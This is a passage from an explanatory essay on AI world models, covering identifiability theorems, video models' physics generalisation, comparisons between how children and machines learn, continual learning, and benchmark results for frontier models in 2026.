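Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a number and its value a moment later, and η is the noise. Under these conditions, the encoder with the lowest possible loss outputs the true numbers, up to a rotation or reflection.

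The reason is that any curved distortion makes the encoder's outputs at neighbouring moments agree less. Suppose ρ is 0.9. If the encoder outputs a joint angle itself, its outputs at two neighbouring moments have a correlation of 0.9. If it outputs the square of the angle, the correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, and for a suitable cubic curve it is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A mixture falls in between. Training pushes the outputs to agree, so it favours the undistorted angle.

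The rotation remains because a round cloud of points looks the same after any rotation. The encoder might output the sum and difference of the two angles (each divided by √2) instead of the angles themselves. This is harmless for many plans. Rotation preserves distances, so the actions that bring the arm closest to its goal in the summaries also do so in reality.

The Gaussian condition is harder to satisfy. Klindt and colleagues prove that within their class of worlds, no other distribution gives this guarantee. They argue that many useful quantities are sums of many small influences and so tend towards a bell curve. But many others don't. For example, a door is usually open or shut, and a cup on a table can't be further left than the table's edge. Klindt and colleagues also prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually when training falls short of the optimum, but that result still assumes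 a Gaussian world.

This mattered in their own test, where they trained encoders on pictures of a simulated two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, a linear probe recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. When the pictures came from an agent using the arm to reach targets, the R² was about 0.8 at the best spacing between frames and often much lower. An agent with a goal visits a narrower, more lopsided set of positions than random movement does, which is also why random routes gave the taxi models better maps than the shortest routes did. The theorem also doesn't cover the effects of actions, which a planner has to learn separately.

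Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, remove most of the remaining ambiguity by looking at which parts of the observation each number in the summary affects. In their example, a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both. No statistic of the cloud's shape can reveal this mixing, because the cloud is round.

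Suppose the cup's position affects 300 pixels and the knife's affects 200 others. If each number in the summary describes one object, there are 500 links between numbers and pixels. There are 1,000 links if both numbers mix the two positions, because each number then affects all 500 pixels. DSReg rotates the summary to minimize the number of links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers the underlying numbers, though not their order or signs, provided that no two of them affect exactly the same parts of the observation and that effects don't cancel out exactly. The method works on already trained models.

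The first of those provisos is hard to meet with raw video. If the cup and the knife can each appear anywhere in the picture, both will affect every pixel at some point, and so will the cup's horizontal and vertical positions. The observation would then need parts that belong more clearly to one object or another. DSReg also starts from the earlier theorem's result, so it depends on the same Gaussian condition.

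### Physical laws outside the training range

Like the orbit experiments, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the law behind what it predicts. Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained diffusion models on up to three million simulated videos of balls that moved steadily, collided, or flew through the air. They gave each model the first few frames of a video, had it generate the rest, and measured the speed of the balls in the generated frames.

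Within the range of sizes and speeds seen in training, the models were almost perfect, and they improved with more data and more parameters. Outside that range, their errors were many times larger, and adding data or parameters didn't help much. A model trained only on fast balls sped up a slow one to resemble its training videos. When the training set also contained mirror images of those videos, the model sometimes reversed a slow ball's direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, models shown a new combination kept the colour and changed the shape.

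So the models seem to have copied the most similar training example. But they did much better at new combinations of familiar things. In a more complicated simulator, where several kinds of object fell and bounced off one another, the share of generated videos that broke physical laws fell from 67% to 10% when the number of scene types in training rose from 6 to 60.

The second result is encouraging for large video models, because most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar objects at familiar speeds. Given the first result, however, there is reason to be cautious about using them for engineering or discovery, where the interesting cases lie outside what anyone has filmed. Nothing in the training data showed that slow balls obey the same rule as fast ones. Physicists assume they do because they prefer simple laws, but a diffusion model has no strong bias toward such laws.

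### Tests of physical common sense

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by checking whether the babies look for longer at impossible events. Researchers can test a video model in a similar way by measuring how far its prediction differs from what happens next. LeWorldModel's error rose sharply when Maes and colleagues made an object in a simulation jump suddenly to another place, but it didn't rise significantly when an object suddenly changed colour, which is just as impossible.

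In February 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that an earlier V-JEPA model distinguished possible videos from impossible ones 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, scored much closer to chance. The result seemed to support JEPA strongly. A few months later an overlapping group released IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes, viewed from both still and moving cameras. It covers four principles: objects don't vanish, change form, jump from place to place or pass through each other. People got nearly everything right. Most models, including those that process text and video together, scored about 50%, the same as guessing, and V-JEPA 2 did only a little better.

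The drop from 98% to nearly chance suggests that the first test was too easy, or that the model could apply what it knew only in simple scenes. These scores date from June 2025, well before Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra, so they show only where the field stood then. Near-chance scores are still surprising for models that had watched a million hours of video in which objects never passed through each other.

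Judging whether a video is physically possible is also easier than predicting it accurately. Most viewers wouldn't notice if a ball fell a fifth too slowly, but a robot trained on such videos would close its hand at the wrong moment. *WorldBench* (2026) therefore tests generative models on separate physical concepts, including the constants that govern motion. It argues that models such as Cosmos must match real motion very closely before anyone can rely on them for training data.

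### Worlds that respond to the user

The newest generative models are interactive. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through, rendered at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes without an explicit three-dimensional map, and the model's memory of places the user has left lasts up to about a minute. If a user paints a wall, turns away and turns back, the paint is usually still there. DeepMind also had one of its software agents pursue simple goals in these worlds.

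An interactive model like Genie 3 predicts the results of actions, as LeCun says a world model should, but it uses the method he considers hopeless. He could answer that Genie 3 mostly predicts what the user would see while walking around, which is much easier than predicting what happens when fingers close on a wet glass. Genie 3 does allow only a small range of actions.

Later versions have mostly brought wider access and new uses. In January 2026 Google opened Genie to some subscribers, in sessions of up to 60 seconds. In February Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, announced a simulator built on Genie 3 that generates rare events for its cars to practise on. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released its model Atlas to developers in November, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s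 IPO* (2026). Such models already provide useful practice material. It is harder to establish whether an agent can rely on them to choose its next action, because a simulation that looks good can still mispredict what an action would do.

### Planning over longer periods

Nearly all the planning in these experiments spans only seconds. V-JEPA 2-AC trained on four-second clips, and in the comparison with Cosmos it planned only one movement ahead. Placing a cup took up to 18 movements, or about five minutes of computing, and worked because a person had supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. LeWorldModel's developers list short planning horizons as its first limitation.

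Assran and colleagues say planning further ahead is hard because each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Looking further ahead is hard even when there are no actions to choose. On a test that uses videos of people cooking, V-JEPA 2 predicted one second ahead and had the right next action among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with the previous best of 27.6%. It did worse at longer intervals.

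LeCun's proposed solution is to plan at several levels of detail, and in April 2026 he and several colleagues published a method for this in *Hierarchical planning with latent world models*. The method is far from handling his example of planning a journey to another city, where the difficult part is learning what the higher levels should contain. A picture of the cup in the gripper might be a useful intermediate goal for a robot arm, but it isn't obvious what picture would represent having bought a train ticket.

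The longest sequence of actions produced using a learned video model is in the game Minecraft. In September 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, which learned to predict the game from recordings of people playing it, then practised with rewards inside its own predictions. Finding diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the real game, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It learned how to act in advance, by imitation and reward, and doesn't search for a plan while it plays. This fits Silver's view at least as well as LeCun's.

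Companies may have gone further than this in private. DeepMind announced Genie 3 without a technical paper or any measurement of how often its predictions match what would really happen. AMI Labs, the company best placed to prove LeCun right, had about a dozen staff and no product in June 2026, according to Tech Times. Outsiders can compare language models using published losses and hundreds of benchmark scores, but for video they have only a few robot trials, some simulated games and many demonstrations that the companies picked themselves.

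## Comparisons with how children and animals learn

Most four-year-olds can pick up a cup from an unfamiliar table, which the robots in those trials often failed to do. LeCun has long used children to argue that machines learn from the wrong data. Part of his argument is a calculation of how much information a learner gets from rewards, teachers and the senses. The sums are easy to check, but they don't fully support his conclusions. Experiments that give a machine roughly as much data as a child gets are better evidence. Unlike most AI models, children also never stop learning.

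### Counting bits, synapses and bytes

In his 2017 slides, LeCun estimated that a machine gets a few bits of feedback per attempt from reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits from each labelled example, and millions from predicting video. The right label out of 1,000 gives about 10 bits, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000, while a second of video contains millions of pixels. LeCun argued that the more a machine has to predict, the larger the network people can train, so only predicting sensory data would provide enough feedback to train a very large one.

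The same slides describe the bits from video as "unreliable". Describing the leaves on a tree takes far more bits than describing the colour of the traffic light beside it, but a learner driver needs to know the colour of the light. The gains from reward training also showed that a few relevant bits can be more useful than millions of others.

LeCun's slides quote a related argument that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, made in 2014. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections whose strengths change as we learn, and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds. Setting the strength of every synapse would therefore take about 100,000 pieces of information per second. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, at perhaps 10 bits a word, gets only about 6 bits per second from language. Hinton concluded that the rest has to come from perception.

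This assumes that data must fix each synapse separately, just as two points are needed to fix the two numbers that define a straight line. But large neural networks often work well with more parameters than training examples, because training tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit. In 2023 Hinton himself drew a very different conclusion from similar numbers. He suggested that language models might have a better learning algorithm than the brain, because with at most about a trillion connections they stored far more facts than any person knows.

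LeCun's best-known comparison is between the visual data a young child receives and the text used to train a large language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and if each carries one byte per second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the model's training text. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still making this comparison in July 2026. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) describes an earlier version that assumed 10 bytes per second for each fibre and less training text, so that the child received about 50 times as much data as the model.

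A LessWrong post, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, recalculates the figures using measurements of guinea pig retinas, which suggest about 10 bits per second per fibre. It also allows for the overlap between the two eyes' views, and counts text by its estimated information content instead of its size on disk. The post calculates totals for a 12-year-old, and the last row of the table applies its rates to a four-year-old.

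| Version | Child's visual data by age four | Text for a language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's earlier count | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 57 |
| LeCun's later count | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 1 |
| Rates from the LessWrong post | 9 × 10^13 bytes | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 4 |

These ratios don't measure how much a child learns. By LeCun's later count, a baby who stares at a white ceiling for an hour receives 7 gigabytes, as much as about 12,000 novels. LeCun answers, as Le also records, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. He is right that a machine can't learn to predict data with no redundancy, such as a list of coin flips. But once a baby has learned that the ceiling stays where it is, another hour of looking at it teaches the baby almost nothing. The extra bytes also didn't make video easier to learn from. In a conversation published as *Learning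 Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he had focused on video because "if we can do video, we can do everything", and was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text instead.

The best evidence against the byte count is that people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes this point in a comment on the LessWrong post, where he estimates from memory that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. On those figures, a blind four-year-old has received about 10^12 bytes, a hundredth of what a language model gets from text.

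Blind children still get plenty of experience of the physical world, as LeCun could point out, because they drop things, bump into furniture and feel the shape of a cup. But children with spinal muscular atrophy, some of whom can barely move from infancy, usually develop normal intelligence too. Human intelligence therefore doesn't seem to depend on a large amount of any one kind of sensory data. These cases don't show whether it could develop from text alone, because every child has some experience of the physical world.

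### What animals and babies know early

Evolution may have done some of the learning before a child is born, but the genome is too small to store a trained brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, or about 0.00006 bits per synapse. Dwarkesh Patel concludes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that evolution is a poor analogy for pretraining. He thinks evolution supplied something more like the settings of the learning algorithm and the goals that drive it.

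A small genome can still encode useful knowledge, because a short rule can determine a huge number of connections. Newborn foals walk within hours, too soon to have learned by trial and error. In 2024 Justin Wood and colleagues tested newly hatched chicks raised in a virtual world where objects jumped to a different place whenever they were out of sight. The chicks saw thousands of these jumps and never saw a hidden object stay put, yet they searched as if hidden objects stayed where they were, just like chicks raised with normal objects. A system that learned only by predicting what it saw would have learned to expect hidden objects to move.

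Nobody can raise human babies this way, so it is harder to tell what they know from birth. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then put a box behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped against it, even though they were already used to the full swing. Later experiments found similar results at three and a half months. Some psychologists think the babies were reacting to simpler features of the display. Babies also don't usually search for hidden objects until about eight months.

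A five-month-old has been awake for perhaps 1,500 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video, about 700 times as much, and did only slightly better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones in IntPhys 2. The comparison slightly favors the babies, because they saw one simple display, and an earlier V-JEPA also did well on simple scenes. Even so, babies seem to need far less visual experience, either because they start with some of this knowledge or because they learn more efficiently from what they see.

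Babies also choose what to learn about. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. The babies then preferred that toy to a new one. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. This supports LeCun's view that prediction matters, since the babies were responding to a failed prediction. It also supports Sutton and Silver, because the babies then experimented with the toy, which a model training on a fixed set of videos can't do.

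Adults rely on this early knowledge when they seem to learn quickly. In a 2018 study that the LessWrong post describes, Rachit Dubey and colleagues kept the rules of a simple video game but changed its appearance to hide clues such as which shapes were ladders and which were monsters. People needed less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 with the main clues hidden, and their exploration became almost random. Most of these changes had little effect on a reinforcement learning program because it had never used the clues. Much of people's advantage over programs in games like Frostbite therefore comes from what they already know about things like ladders and monsters.

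### Language models with a child's share of words

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as many. People may need less data because their brains are bigger than the models, since larger models need less data to reach the same loss. LeCun doubted in 2024 that size explains much, because a cat has about as many synapses as GPT-4 reportedly has parameters (quoted in *LLM vs. a cat?*, a post on the blog Language Log). A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion in total.

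Patel uses the scaling law from the Chinchilla paper to show how little size could help. In a model that makes the best use of its computing power, the part of the loss due to limited size is about 0.82 times the part due to limited data. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size. It could therefore reach the same total with 1.82 times as much loss from limited data, which means training on

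$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

times less text. (Patel rounds this to 10.) A factor of 8.5 hardly dents a gap of a million. The law describes one type of model that reads each text about once, so a different type might do much better, but making existing models bigger would not be enough.

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a person encounters. Entrants train a language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, including transcribed speech to children, stories and film subtitles. Since 2025, entrants may train a model on its text for at most about ten passes. The usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

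Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the leading BabyLM Challenge entries and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The best model scored 81% on BLiMP, a grammar test, after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score nearly 90%. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), some of the first challenge's winners outscored Llama 2 on the competition's tests, although Llama 2 had trained on about 2 trillion tokens. So a model can learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests from roughly as many words as a child hears.

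The models do worse on sentences that require a rule rarely evident from ordinary examples. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, would give "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children hardly ever make that mistake. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the correct rule. They also report that models in another study, trained on either 10 million or 50 million words, were barely better than chance at forming questions.

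Making the training data more like a child's hasn't helped consistently. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting easy sentences first has rarely made much difference either. Bazin and colleagues infer that these models learn differently from children. That seems right, but it applies to small models, mostly from university groups, and doesn't show how well a leading company could do if it tried to train on 100 million words.

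Common sense is much harder to learn from so little text. In September 2026, ten of the leading models on the public ranking for the fourth challenge's 10-million-word track scored between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where random guessing would give 37.5% (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). With 100 million words, the best score on a test of elementary world knowledge was 59.5%, where guessing would give about 50% (*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). These results fit LeCun's view that children get common sense from something other than words. Much larger models do well on such questions, but they have read far more text.

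If so, training on pictures as well as text should help, but so far it hasn't. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child experiences, and few teams have entered this part of the challenge.

A less obvious gap is in how the models learn after training. Large language models can often pick up a new notation from one or two examples in a prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that this ability doesn't develop reliably with so little training data. They cite evidence that the mechanisms behind it appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is far more language than any child encounters.

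### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how many of a child's first words a fairly ordinary neural network could learn from recordings made by a camera on the child's head. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child, Sam, when he was between 6 and 25 months old. This covers about 1% of the time he was awake.

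One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for the words an adult was saying at that moment. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the words had occurred together, and less similar when they came from different moments. A single frame could mislead the network, because a parent may say "ball" while the child is looking at the floor. Over many examples, though, "ball" occurs with balls more often than with anything else.

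Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test. Brenden Lake, who led the research, had argued in 2017 that neural networks learn far less efficiently than people, but he later told Scientific American that existing models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise usefully.

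The result holds for more than one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data from three children, and networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with objects. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a system that first picks out objects in the video and follows them from frame to frame. It scored 2.6 points higher than the 2024 network.

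But most of these words named visible things, such as "crib" and "car", and a child also has to learn words like "want", "later" and "because". The network read transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of speech. The camera also misses part of what a child does. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes an eye-tracking study in which infants who heard a toy's name tended to look at just one of the toys in view. A child's attention may therefore solve much of the matching problem that the network had to solve by averaging.

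The network also trained on its data many times in shuffled order, while Sam lived through each moment once, in sequence. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who argues that such differences undermine any conclusion about how children learn. They matter less if the question is only whether the information is there to be learned. But shuffling hides a difficulty, because neural networks are bad at learning things one after another.

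### Learning without forgetting

A nurse who starts work on a new ward knows its routines after a month and still knows them a year later. By contrast, the parameters (weights) of most language models stay fixed after release, so conversations do not change them.

Updating the weights continually is risky because new training can erase old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It occurs even in a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, whose output is *ax* + *by*. A network with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 has correctly learned to output 2 for the input *x* = 1, *y* = 1. It then trains on a new example, in which *x* = 1, *y* = 0 should give 0. Because *y* is 0, the error depends only on *a*, so training reduces *a* to 0 and leaves *b* unchanged. The network now outputs 1 instead of 2 for the old input. Training on both examples together would have found *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, which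 give the right answer for each.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly forgot how to add one. The usual remedy for this kind of forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. According to an influential theory from 1995, the hippocampus does something similar, storing new experiences quickly and then replaying them so that the rest of the brain can learn them gradually. A machine may not need to store much for replay to work. Yang and Ren showed in 2025 that a vision model trained on a child's video once, in order, could do nearly as well as one trained in the ordinary way, while storing far fewer frames than the video contained.

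Forgetting can also be hard to detect, because a test that reuses old questions can miss it. Yang and colleagues found in small controlled tasks that a model could recover its performance on familiar examples without recovering the ability to handle new ones.

AI companies mostly avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model more to read. The simplest way is a long context, in which the model rereads everything so far. In early 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this with questions that shared no key words with the relevant passage. For example, a long text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model had to say who had been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens. Models quickly got better at using long contexts. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 could almost always retrieve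 the right one of four similar items from up to 256,000 tokens, though this kind of question is easier. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 256,000 tokens is about two and a half weeks of full-time work.

For longer jobs, a model can write notes. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a notes file, combined with automatic deletion of stale material from the context, improved its agents' performance on an internal search test by 39%. But Qizheng Zhang and colleagues described an agent that rewrote its notes after each task and, in one step, cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no notes. The researchers fixed this by having the agent add and edit short separate entries. Even good notes may leave out a lot that matters, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software also preserved its reasoning.

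Other researchers update a model's weights during use, as happens in some world models for planning. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT trained a model to rewrite a passage as a list of facts and implications, then to train itself on the list. It could then correctly answer 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

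Jessy Lin and colleagues greatly reduced this forgetting later that year. Their model had a large memory with many slots, and they updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. After the model learned the new facts, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%. The drop was 89% when they updated all the weights and 71% when they used a common method that trains only a small set of added weights.

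Arnuv Tandon and colleagues trained a model to keep adjusting its weights as it read, by predicting the text. It made as good use of 128,000 tokens as a model that could look back at all of them, and ran 2.7 times faster, but it was much worse at finding exact details. People also have trouble recalling exact details from a long book they have read.

Researchers had known about forgetting for decades by 2016, and LeCun listed episodic memory that September, so continual learning is not one of the unknown obstacles he warned about that year. Engineers seem to be removing this obstacle for remembering facts, instructions and past events, but progress on skills is less clear. People who practise the violin improve in ways they couldn't write down for someone else, and none of these experiments lasted nearly as long as the months over which a new employee improves.

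Companies also have reasons besides forgetting to keep weights fixed. They can test one fixed model before release, whereas a million models that each learned from a different customer would be expensive to store and hard to check. Companies update their models by training new versions every few months, which helps with skills that many customers need but doesn't help a model learn the habits of a single hospital ward.

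### What an analogy with biology can show

People develop general intelligence from about 200 million words and 18 years or so of experience. Trillions of tokens therefore aren't strictly necessary, and much better learning methods may exist. But the human example doesn't prove that machines need those methods. LeCun's 2016 argument began with the claim that most human and animal learning is unsupervised. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that machines must learn the same way. Language models, for example, became fluent by reading more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes.

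LeCun's view of human intelligence also weakens the comparison. He told Manyika that it is "very specialized" and consists of abilities that evolved because they were useful for survival. If so, children may learn about faces, objects and speech quickly because humans evolved to do so. They take years to learn long division, which computers have done easily for decades. How quickly a child learns to handle a cup would then be weak evidence of how quickly a general learning algorithm should learn.

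It is hard to compare fairly how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager needs only a few dozen hours of practice, but has already spent some 16 years learning how things move. The LessWrong post adds that the computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Byrnes replies that the gap remains even after allowing for the teenager's earlier experience. He thinks that anyone who had an algorithm that could learn to drive in 30 hours, after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, would have used it, because that would be far easier than what the car companies did. This is a good argument that something is missing, though the missing part could be computing power as well as a better algorithm.

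How much this matters depends on the job. Patel points out that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently, because it trains the model once and the model then uses what it learned in billions of sessions. That works for common tasks with plentiful examples, such as bookkeeping, but much less well for repairing the only machine of its kind, where an engineer has to learn from the first few things that go wrong.

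## What current systems can and cannot do

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but they can't yet be trusted with the ordinary work of a small research organisation. Assessments like these need dates, because several weaknesses that looked fundamental in early 2026 had disappeared by the autumn.

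### Mathematics and physics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning the problems had become too easy to show which of the best models was better.

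Those problems had known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI published an attempt on problems that mostly did not. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt. The model produced 722 manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker.

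The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. Most mathematicians would be delighted with that rate on open problems, but news coverage of a single famous proof can make the rate seem higher, because the failed attempts go unreported.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. If a ring-shaped ripple on a pond travels inwards, all of it reaches the centre at once and throws up a tall spike. The spike is brief, so the wave is much calmer averaged over a second than at that instant. The conjecture sets a precise limit on the wave's average roughness. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the proof to 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture,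 which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, while the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error in this estimate can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit applies however far one counts.

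In physics, the October study *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al.) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers at first looked wrong, but the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

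People chose the questions in nearly all this work. Hassabis wants a general AI to come up with important conjectures too, and there is weaker evidence that current systems can do this. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days, with budgets of $3,000. They read the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject". Many human papers get the same scores, although other people have usually persuaded the author to drop the worst ideas first.

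### Software tasks measured by how long people take

METR, the organisation that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, measures progress in software by the length of the tasks that models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and tested models on the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that it completes half the time. The researchers fit a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

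$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely give the model four-hour tasks.

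In early 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. Models have since improved a great deal and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

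It may not be possible to measure the newest models' time horizons reliably. Paying three professionals $100 an hour to each complete 20 tasks of 200 hours would cost METR $1.2 million, and the tasks might be too easy for the latest models by the time the people finished. The LessWrong discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* includes a prediction that METR may be able to tell whether AI makes research ten times faster, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours. METR's latest finding is accordingly about the speed of improvement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

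The limit to well-specified tasks is important because, in the 2025 study, models did much worse on messier tasks with less structure, although they seemed to be improving on those at a similar rate. It also matters which people a model is compared with. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, so work that counts as ten hours for a newcomer may take an insider an hour or two. Much of what an experienced employee knows about a project is not written down where a model could read it.

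### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly, using games that come without instructions. Its designers expected people to remain more efficient learners than machines for some time, and at the launch in March 2026 people still were. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* lists four leading models, all of which scored below 1%. The later scores are from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

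| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Some of the jump in September probably came from the software that preserved the model's reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without it, which was still twice the best score from July. Not all language models have this skill. When tested in October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but 5.81% on these games.

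ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than this baseline on average. Such models need enormous numbers of examples in training, but after that they can learn at least some new things faster than most people. This is a serious problem for the view that they can learn only from that many examples.

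GPT-6 Astra's method is also relevant to LeCun's argument. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. For a maze game with guards, in another setup that let it run code, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare those predictions with what happened on the screen. So a system built on a language model constructed an explicit world model during the game, tested it, and planned with it. LeCun's claim that almost no agents built on language models can predict the results of their actions is no longer true in this type of environment.

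The games are still far simpler than ordinary life. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end.

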